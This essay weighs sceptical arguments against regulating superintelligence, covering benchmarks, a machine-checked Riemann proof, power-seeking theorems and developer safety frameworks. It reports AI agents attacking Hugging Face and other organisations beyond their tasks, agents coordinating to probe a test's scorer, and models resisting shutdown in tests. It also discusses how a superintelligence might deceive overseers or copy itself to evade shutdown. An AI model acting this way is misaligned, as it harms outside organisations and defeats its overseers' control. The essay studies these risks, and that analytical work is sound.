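A rough calculation shows that models' ability to complete long tasks can grow much faster than their prediction error falls. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, or about eight doublings. If each doubling had required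 halving the prediction error, developers would have needed 2¹⁶⁰ (about 10⁴⁸) times the compute, which is far more than anyone has.

Some of the progress came from training models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and from letting them reason for longer before they reply. A sceptic can fairly say this proves that making models bigger was not enough. But it also shows that the companies found other ways to improve them within a few years. Returns to these newer methods may diminish too, but nobody can predict when from the 0.05 exponent.

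### The test results

The sceptics' predictions about particular abilities have been less accurate than their general diagnosis. François Chollet, the critic of the intelligence explosion, designed a series of puzzles called ARC-AGI to measure how well a system learns something new rather than recalls its training. When the second set, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in March 2025, plain language models scored about zero and models that reason at length scored in single digits. In February 2026, Google reported that its Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on the same set.

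The third set, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The best frontier model scored 0.5% when the set came out in March 2026. Models play the games through software called a harness. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It treats 62.7% as the score to compare with other models and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

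The 37-point gap between the two scores is relevant to LeCun's complaint about memory. The model was the same, so the difference came from the software around it, which helped it keep track of what it had done. This suggests that engineers can partly make up for a missing faculty without the scientific breakthrough that seems necessary, although the model isn't learning in a lasting way, because its parameters don't change. The games are also far simpler than a kitchen or a busy road, so even a score of 99.9% does little to answer his doubts about AI in the physical world.

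In mathematics the improvement was just as steep. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems with definite answers. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% in July 2025 and that Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, after which Epoch AI, which maintains the set, declared it saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Some of the early failures may have been correct answers to faulty questions, but that can't explain most of the rise.

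METR's horizons need more caution. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its present suite has too few tasks that long, so they can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down in 2026. A correction in March 2026 cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The tasks are mostly software work that a computer can grade, unlike most office work. The horizons are also set at 50% success, and a model that fails half the time is the sort of unreliable worker that Marcus describes. METR's separate horizon for 80% success partly answers this objection. It is shorter, but the UK's AI Security Institute found that it was doubling about every four months, so reliability on these tasks has also been rising quickly.

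### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that certain zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers all lie on one line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument.

A proof that a computer accepts can still mislead if it proves a slightly different statement from the advertised one or if the checker has a bug. The groups behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, checked for both problems and announced the next day that they had "full confidence" in the proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the library's own statement of the hypothesis, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several separately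 written checkers then accepted the proof, and two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, as Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports.

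Jennifer Nielsen, a physics student, drew a large audience by claiming that the code does not prove the hypothesis. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale*, finds that the experts still consider the proof sound. So by December 2026 the result was about as secure as machine checking can make it, but nobody, including Alpöge, yet fully understood the argument. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

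The proof is evidence against one version of the sceptical case, that language models only recombine what people have written. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argued that they lack the creative leaps of human genius, and IT之家 likens his view to LeCun's. Mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or an unsuspected link between existing kinds, as Terence Tao of UCLA said in March. Alpöge did supply the plan. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as saying that he chose to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting and steered Claude to the right analogue. But he also credits Claude with dozens of steps that left him "in awe", some in areas of mathematics he had not mastered.

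This result partly supports Marcus, because a neural network that writes, paired with a symbolic program that checks its work, is close to the hybrid he recommends. But that means the hybrid already exists and has solved the most famous problem in mathematics. If "current methods" excludes it, step 1 of the argument may be true, but step 2 is false.

It is unclear how far the result generalises. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematics and code are unusual in that a computer can check answers instantly, so a model can practise without limit. Nobody can grade a diplomatic strategy that way. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", and he points out that AI research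 is largely testable. If he is right, an AI that is good enough at AI research could help to close the gap between mathematics and everything else.

### AI systems that do AI research

Recursive self-improvement could make today's shortcomings a poor guide to the future. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes the most careful case against the singularity hypothesis in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He defines it as the claim that self-improving AI would grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate, for long enough to far surpass people.

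A simple model, which is not Thorstad's own, helps to show what is in dispute. Let *I* be all the research effort so far and *A* the ability of the AI systems that do the research. Suppose that ability depends on past effort as

*A* = *I*^*r*,

and that new effort arrives at a rate equal to *A*, since the AI systems are the researchers. Then everything depends on *r*. If *r* is 1, ability grows exponentially. If *r* is 2, it heads for infinity within a finite time, so in practice it shoots up until something else, such as a shortage of chips, stops it. If *r* is ½, ability grows in a straight line, and there is no explosion even though the AI does all the work.

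Thorstad gives several reasons to expect something like a low *r*. Good ideas get harder to find. Economists have estimated that keeping chips improving at the same pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Intelligence may also grow more slowly than the resources used to produce it. In chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in performance. The slowest part of a process also limits its overall speed. If AI did nine tenths of research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only ten times as fast.

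Like Chollet's bottlenecks, these are good reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion, but not to expect AI to stay below human level, since even steady linear progress eventually passes any fixed level. Thorstad also draws on fields where humans did the research, and the number of trained humans grows slowly, whereas a company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its computers allow.

The companies report that AI is doing more of the work. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The companies made all these measurements themselves,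 and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude leads. According to Help Net Security, a person still had to step in on more than half of the intern's successful tasks of four to eight hours.

One of the few outside tests was less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, but the outcome fits the view that the agents' judgement about what is worth concluding lags behind their technical skill.

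So far the shift has not visibly changed the overall rate of progress. The leading score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by about 16 points a year between August 2025 and September 2026, close to the earlier trend of 14 or 15. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback loops were "not currently strong enough" for runaway progress.

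These findings are consistent with the companies' figures. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The actual speed-up would be smaller, because Claude takes time and needs supervision, and would be hard to see in a noisy index. If Claude did 90% of the work, the limit would be ten times. The word "currently" is therefore important in Cunningham and colleagues' judgement, because Claude's share went from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, although the easiest work to hand over probably went first.

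### When forecasters expect it

Published forecasts range from the present to the next century. They are for different events, mostly AGI or something close to it, and superintelligence would presumably come later.

| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, November 2026 | Superintelligence | Already here |
| Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, October 2026 | Superintelligence | Possibly in 12 to 18 months |
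| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026: superforecasters | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026: experts | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 (median) |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 (even odds) |
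| The same survey | Machines could take over every occupation | 2116 (even odds) |

The last two rows are a reason to be cautious about relying on surveys. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could surely take over every occupation, yet the researchers put the two events 69 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that such framing effects are large, that people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to become AI researchers, and that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI.

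Forecasters do have a track record on smaller milestones, and recently they have expected them later than they happened. In a 2025 survey that the review describes, a quarter of the experts gave only a 30% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous math problems, by 2040. OpenAI announced a solution to one, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026. Superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) then gave a 10% chance that another would be solved by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI. The Riemann hypothesis was resolved in November, though Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof.

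Forecasts about the physical world have often been too optimistic, so this is not a reason to move every predicted date earlier. In 2016 Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017. Together, the two kinds of error suggest that abilities a computer can test will arrive earlier than forecast and abilities that need a body will arrive later.

Certainty about whether superintelligence is coming seems hard to justify either way. Common Dreams reports that the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein says there is "no risk superintelligence is coming", while Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, says it "is arriving". Wang has an interest in that prediction because he runs a laboratory with superintelligence in its name, although he also warned that people could lose control.

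### From "not by current methods" to "wait"

Even if LeCun is right that language models will never reach superintelligence, the advice to wait before regulating follows only if both the missing idea is a long way off and governments could legislate before it arrives.

LeCun himself is trying to replace current methods. His company, AMI, has raised $1.03 billion to build systems with world models, lasting memory and the ability to plan. He gives no date for the first of them, and he may fail. But if he succeeds, the data centres, engineers and investors that language models attracted will already be in place, so a promising paper could quickly lead to a powerful system. The AAAI panel's list of separate gaps is more reassuring here than LeCun's view that language models are a dead end, because researchers would probably fill several gaps one at a time, which would give more warning.

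Legislation is slow. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, and most of its duties began later. In the United States, Sanders has called on "the new Democratic majority" that the November 2026 elections produced to pass his ban, but Trump could veto it until January 2029. Waiting until then would be too late if Turner is right about the date, but it would leave about three years if Metaculus is right and time for several attempts if the survey experts are right.

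A government could instead wait for a clear sign and then act. If the law takes three years, the sign would have to come at least three years before superintelligence, and people would have to agree on what it was. The Riemann hypothesis is a discouraging precedent. Yudkowsky calls it the result people had named in advance as the warning of dangerously advanced AI. When it came, LeCun responded by pointing to self-driving cars. His own examples would make poor warning signs, since a system could surpass people at research and hacking years before it could drive through a snowstorm.

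Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for patience in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect the effects of AI to take decades even if the methods improve quickly, because businesses have to turn methods into products and people have to adopt them, as happened with electricity. This argument is persuasive about jobs and productivity but less persuasive about accidents, because a dangerous system can do harm before anyone adopts it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, did so during a test.

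The sceptics' argument makes an immediate pause look less urgent, but it does little to weaken the case for a ban that would apply only to superintelligence, because such a ban would restrict little while superintelligence remained far away. The argument also creates a difficulty for compute thresholds. If superintelligence comes from a method that learns as efficiently as a child, or from hybrids that need a hundredth of the energy, then a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover the language models that LeCun considers a dead end and could miss the superintelligent system. Someone who accepts his diagnosis therefore has a good reason to want rules that are triggered by what a system can do.

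## The argument that it would not be dangerous

Superintelligence could be possible, and even close, without being a threat. People who expect it to be harmless usually give one of four reasons: machines have no urge to survive or dominate, greater intelligence brings better values, institutions limit what intelligence can achieve, or people would notice a threat in time to stop it.

### Machines without a drive to dominate

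LeCun argues that a superintelligent machine will not want to preserve itself unless someone programs it to. The psychologist Steven Pinker likewise suspects that people who fear a takeover are projecting human traits onto machines. Humans want to live and to beat their rivals because evolution favoured ancestors who did. Software did not evolve this way, so it seems odd to expect it to mind being switched off.

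The usual reply is instrumental convergence, which doesn't require a built-in drive:

1. A capable AI agent has some final goal, such as calculating as many digits of π as possible.
2. Some things help with almost any goal. An agent calculates no digits while it is off, it stops trying if someone changes its goal, and it works faster with more computers.
3. So a rational agent will seek survival, an unchanged goal and more resources as means, even if it doesn't value them for their own sake.
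4. People can switch the agent off, and they use energy and matter that it could use. So it has a reason to get them out of the way.

The π example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made the argument famous in *Superintelligence* (2014). If he is right, a superintelligence could be dangerous even if LeCun is correct that machines have no instinct for survival.

The weak point is the move from step 2 to step 3, because something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take more time than the money is worth to him and would probably fail.

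Step 4 needs even more support. Thorstad observes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that most people pursue money, but few rob banks for it, because robbery would violate their other values. Almost nobody seeks permanent control of humanity. An argument for catastrophe has to show that many AI agents would want power so much, and care so little about the effect on people, that they would accept disempowering everyone to get it.

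### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to put instrumental convergence on a mathematical footing. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

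Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, *V*(*s*) is the total the agent would collect from *s* onwards if it acted optimally, and E is the average over reward functions. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in shutdown stays there forever and gets ½ on average. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one and gets ⅔ on average, because that is the average of the larger of two random numbers. With *n* states to choose from, the average is *n*/(*n* + 1). If an agent's power is the average reward it can get, it has more power when it has more options, and it has the least in shutdown.

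Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of 100 states, one of which is shutdown, and cares only about its average reward in the long run. If 100 different rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, shutdown gets the highest reward in 1% of the shuffles. In the other 99%, the best policy is to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove a more general but weaker result, that for any reward function, at least as many shuffles favour ending up elsewhere as favour ending up in shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, staying alive is optimal under most scoring rules, including ones very different from the real game's.

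The theorems apply to agents that act optimally in a finite world, and the paper admits that even superhuman systems rarely do. It only conjectures that such agents would gather resources at the expense of everyone else, which is the step that matters most for catastrophe. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a later result by Krakovna and Kramar, who argue that an agent that learns its goal in training is also likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But it adds that Turner himself has since argued that trained systems do not optimise reward, and it leaves open whether frontier models are averse to shutdown at all.

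Thorstad objects to the counting by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Dreamland has more options than the rest of the world, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. If real agents would go there, engineers can make them safe by offering them Dreamland. If they would instead see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another, then the number of states doesn't predict what they will do, including whether they will avoid shutdown.

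Thorstad also objects that agents do not get their values by shuffling. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two acts would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he nearly became one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge something similar when they say that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Thorstad seems to be right, because the theorems show that avoiding shutdown is common among possible goals, which is a poor guide to the goals that training produces.

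Gallow finds that convergence is limited even if an AI's desires are random. Using standard decision theory, he concludes that a rational agent with random desires would be more likely to make choices that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to make choices that give it more options later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. For example, it would be irrational for an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible to take over the world first, because that would delay the milk.

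In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow explains that two of these biases conflict when an agent considers seeking power. One favours gaining power because it opens up more plans for later, while the other counts against it because those plans leave more to chance. He says he has no idea which bias is stronger. The second bias is also disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rational agents need not preserve their goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue anything it wants.

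In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis that they will. He agrees that power is useful for most goals, but shows that we often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they give it without knowing its goals. For example, whether a fleet of ships or a laboratory gives an agent more power depends on what the agent wants to do. This is less of a problem when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that can bring about any outcome doesn't need to choose between ships and laboratories.

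That exception is important here, since a superintelligence is the sort of agent that might have such a chance. Suppose an agent can get a fraction *u* of what it wants by cooperating with people. If it tries to seize control, it succeeds with probability *q* and gets everything it wants, or fails and gets nothing. If it has no scruples about the attempt itself, seizing control is rational when

*q* > *u*.

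The agent that fetches milk has a *u* close to 1 and will nearly always cooperate. An agent that wants to turn the solar system into a computer for finding digits of π has a *u* close to 0. For today's systems *q* is practically zero, so cooperation is the better choice for almost any goal. For a superintelligence *q* might be high, and then only modest goals or genuine scruples would hold it back. So the good behaviour of weak systems is poor evidence that strong ones will behave well.

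LeCun and Pinker are right that intelligence doesn't come with a drive to dominate. But whether a superintelligence would leave people alone depends on its goals, so they haven't shown that it would.

### Greater intelligence and better values

One argument is that a superintelligence would want the right things. In a 2024 interview, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said of a hypothetical superintelligence, "I don't believe that it wouldn't care about our values", such as the value that killing all humans is wrong. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the remark as typical of sceptics in the media.

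Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the standard reply. He holds that intelligence does not by itself make an agent want some things rather than others, so a mind could want only to make paperclips, however intelligent it was. This is hard to deny if intelligence is skill at finding means to ends, since many cruel people have been brilliant at getting what they wanted.

But orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible, and Mitchell can reply that developers don't pick from possible minds at random. Gallow grants that this is a fair concern, because an AI trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things a mind could want. Language models also learn from a vast amount of human writing, much of it about right and wrong.

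Thorstad tested this on a famous example from Stuart Russell. A superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone on Earth tumours, because this is the quickest way to run the trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best available, whether it would do this if it were superintelligent and had that goal. It answered that it would not and gave the correct moral reasons.

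Older AI systems sometimes misread instructions in crude ways. In one experiment, an agent that lost points for each dry tomato plant it could see put a bucket over its head instead of watering the plants. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad points out that these systems were very simple, and that a language model can easily explain why hoarding the keys is a mistake. This is decent evidence that language models won't misread instructions as crudely.

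However, the model's answer shows what it knows but not what it would do. A con artist understands his victims' values very well and still cheats them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were breaking instructions, so a better understanding of human values wouldn't necessarily have stopped them.

### The accidents of 2026

The accidents are more informative than the toy experiments because they involved frontier models. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (2026) of the July attack found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

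These agents had a task, and other people's computers looked like a way to do it well. Nobody had given them a drive to break into companies. This is a small-scale example of step 3 of instrumental convergence, and it counts against the view that a machine will overstep its authority only if someone gives it a drive to do so.

Anthropic's three breaches involved two named Claude models and an internal one, and happened in cybersecurity tests that people had misconfigured, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Human error therefore explains part of what happened. The UK's AI Security Institute used simulated targets, to avoid real victims, when it tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for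 on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The safeguards are on for ordinary users, so these figures don't show how often such attacks would happen in practice. Two models are also too few to establish a trend, but the comparison is some evidence against the view that conduct improves with capability.

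There is also some evidence on whether AI systems would try to preserve themselves. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that in certain test scenarios models would disobey direct commands in order to prevent their own shutdown or replacement, even when this would lead to human deaths. The scenarios were fictional, and a model may behave differently when it could really be shut down or replaced, or when it detects signs of a test.

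Together these findings show that frontier systems sometimes act well beyond their authority, but not that they have a will to disempower people. Agents that wanted lasting power would have had little reason to spend their effort on a scoring program. The attacks also didn't take superhuman ability, since human hackers break into companies all the time. The strong claim that Thorstad demands, that AI agents would pursue power to the point of catastrophe, remains unproven, but the accidents undermine confidence that it is false.

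### Capability and power

An AI system that has harmful goals is dangerous only if it can achieve them. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, what it is in a position to do. To harm people on a large scale, a system would need money, machines, permissions and cooperation, all of which people and organisations control. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, without needing drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect supervising AI to become a growing part of people's jobs.

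Some sceptics think a superintelligence would even protect people, because it would depend on them. Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) that it would need humans to supply its energy and chips, and so would have as much reason to preserve them as humans have to preserve the plants that make oxygen. But needing people would give a superintelligence a reason only to keep them alive, not to leave them in charge, and that reason would disappear once robots could do their work.

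A common reply is that people will hand over power voluntarily. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) lists cases in which they already have. Guided missiles make life-and-death decisions, and sometimes fatal mistakes. Trading programs contributed to the 2010 "flash crash", when markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if the country's leaders were dead. Companies also have a commercial reason to give AI more freedom, because an assistant that has to ask permission for everything isn't much use.

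Swoboda and colleagues add that a superintelligence could acquire power without anyone's permission by making money on financial markets, manipulating people, and hacking into the systems it needed. These claims need a little more support. A superintelligence could outperform every human trader and still not make enough money to matter, and there may be things that even the best persuader couldn't convince people of.

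Some limits on a takeover are more robust than others. Passwords, isolated test environments and access permissions are software, and the accidents of 2026 show that they can fail against systems well short of superintelligence. Officials and employees who must approve a request are harder to get past, but people do fall for fraud. Physical limits are the most robust, since even a superintelligence could not build a chip factory overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have a good argument that a takeover would be slower and harder than many people imagine, but the limits they rely on would be least effective in the areas where AI is already strong.

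Their argument is also narrower than opponents of a ban might hope. They regard superintelligence "as usually conceptualized" as incoherent, and they describe a world with AI that is much more advanced than today's but not superintelligent. They don't claim that progress will stop there, and their answer to what comes next is "We do not know." The argument supports their preference for making society more resilient to ordinary AI, but it gives little assurance about the systems that a ban on superintelligence would forbid.

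### Stopping it in time

Pinker has a simple answer to the danger of a malevolent, all-powerful computer: "don't build one." Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI that was trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was himself warning of existential risk, mostly from misuse.) Swoboda and colleagues turn remarks like these into what they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument:

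1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. These include the decision to build it, giving up control of the resources it needs, full automation of the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and the chance to shut it down.
3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. So people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

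Several checkpoints are much safer than one only if their failures are largely independent. If five checkpoints each had a 20% chance of failing, and they failed independently, the chance that all five failed would be 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But their failures wouldn't be independent, because a system that could deceive its developers could probably also deceive the officials who guard the weapons and the engineers who might switch it off. If any system that got past the first checkpoint also got past the others, the chance that all five failed would be 20%.

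Swoboda and colleagues reject the four later checkpoints for this kind of reason. A superintelligence would anticipate a shutdown, and could copy itself elsewhere or make itself so useful to power grids and banks that switching it off would cause chaos. The Hugging Face attack suggests that noticing is also harder than Schmidt assumed. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably done it. People did notice and intervene, but this was a week after the attack ended, and the agents were not superintelligent.

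They find the first checkpoint, the decision to build, more promising. But it requires people to recognise a dangerous system before building it, and then to cooperate in not building it. They doubt that people would do either. New abilities have surprised developers before, and no leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023. (Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for that institute.) Companies have since halted some of their own training after accidents, so restraint is possible, but deciding to halt is much easier after an accident than before one.

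Even if the Checkpoints argument succeeds, it is a strange argument against regulation, because "Don't build one" is what a ban on superintelligence would require. A checkpoint is useful only if someone there has the authority to say no, and an opponent of all rules has to explain who would have that authority.

The second argument that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct, the Argument from Human Frailty, puts the danger in people instead of machines:

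1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with human failings, such as carelessness, malice or poor judgement.
2. So people can reduce the threat by reducing those failings.
3. There are good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence and AI takeover.

The argument has some force, since misconfigured tests were behind several of the accidents and better procedures might have prevented them. But Swoboda and colleagues find that the first premise is either doubtful or empty. Researchers working carefully but separately might produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender can call the failure to coordinate a human failing too, but then every technological disaster counts as one, and the premise no longer helps anyone identify what to fix.

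The conclusion doesn't follow either. Finding out which failings matter most requires studying how a catastrophe might happen, including the takeover scenarios that the argument's proponents would set aside. People may also be unable to overcome their failings well enough, and with superintelligence they might get only one attempt. As Swoboda and colleagues note, Hinton and LeCun disagree so completely about the risk that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong, which is a reason not to rely on expert judgement to catch the problem.

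Human failings are also an ordinary reason for having rules, even when the technology has no will of its own. Governments license pilots and inspect restaurants because people are careless and greedy.

### Danger without a rogue machine

Nielsen argues that even a superintelligence that did exactly what people asked could be catastrophic, because of what some people would ask. He therefore doesn't think the fundamental question is whether machines go rogue. He starts from Bostrom's Vulnerable World hypothesis, that there may be some cheap, easily made technology that could kill most of humanity. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin". Nobody knows of one today, but he considers an engineered virus a plausible candidate. A superintelligence would speed up the discovery of any recipe that exists and let people without special training follow it.

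Access matters so much because the number of people who could cause a disaster matters as well as their intentions. Suppose that each person who has the means uses them in a given year with a probability of one in a million. If *N* people have the means, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*N*.

If one person in a million wanted to cause a catastrophe, the chance that a group of 10 people would include at least one of them is about 1 in 100,000. For 10 million people, it is over 99.99%. The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration, but groups with such intentions have existed. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits, some of them trained scientists, tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s. According to a historian Nielsen cites, police found enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill more than four million people. The cult's attacks killed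 only dozens, largely because it carried them out badly. Nielsen worries that a superintelligence would give such groups the competence Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

One could answer that an aligned superintelligence would refuse to help, but Nielsen thinks this protection is unstable because militaries and people who believe that knowledge should be free will want systems without such limits. Safeguards can also be easy to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open-weight model much more willing to help with dangerous biology. Safeguards have to hold in every capable system, because an attacker needs only one without them.

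Nielsen thinks the best reply is that people have usually dealt with dangerous technologies as problems appeared, as they did with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. They could do so again by controlling laboratory equipment, screening orders for genetic material and using superintelligence itself for defence. He accepts that this will work well at first, but doubts that institutions could keep up if discoveries that used to take a century came within a few years.

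His case depends on whether a recipe for ruin exists and whether defences could stop it, and he admits that the debate still relies on toy models. If every such weapon needs rare materials, as nuclear bombs do, controlling the materials may be enough. But none of the four reasons for expecting superintelligence to be harmless addresses his argument directly. His argument doesn't require a machine with a drive to survive, bad values or power of its own, and switching off one company's system wouldn't help if others had copies. It also means that a government could not safely lift a ban just because developers had learned to control what they build, since it would still have to consider who would be giving the orders.

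## The argument that developers' safety plans suffice

Someone can accept that superintelligence could be dangerous and still trust its developers to make it safe without being compelled. The people who build a system know it better than any official. They would lose their company, and possibly their lives, if it caused a catastrophe. The leading developers have published plans for dealing with dangerous abilities, and anyone they harm can already sue them. On this view, new rules would only add paperwork to what developers have every reason to do anyway.

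Trump holds a version of this view. When six AI companies signed safety commitments with him in September 2026, he told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The premise that developers know their systems best is hard to dispute, because outsiders see mostly what a company shows them. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt, grants in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that regulators don't know how to align advanced AI either. But a developer could still know too little about its system to control it.

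### From threshold to decision

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties safeguards to measured levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. The details differ, but the procedure is roughly the same:

1. The developer picks a dangerous ability, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, and sets a threshold for it.
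2. It tests each new model against the threshold. Testers often use a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests, so that they measure what the model can do and not what it is willing to do.
3. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters on requests or better protection against theft.
4. Someone at the company decides whether the safeguards are good enough to go ahead.

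OpenAI went through these steps for hacking in 2026. Its framework has a High level and a more serious Critical level. In August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, was at the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical and restricted its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Customers got a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

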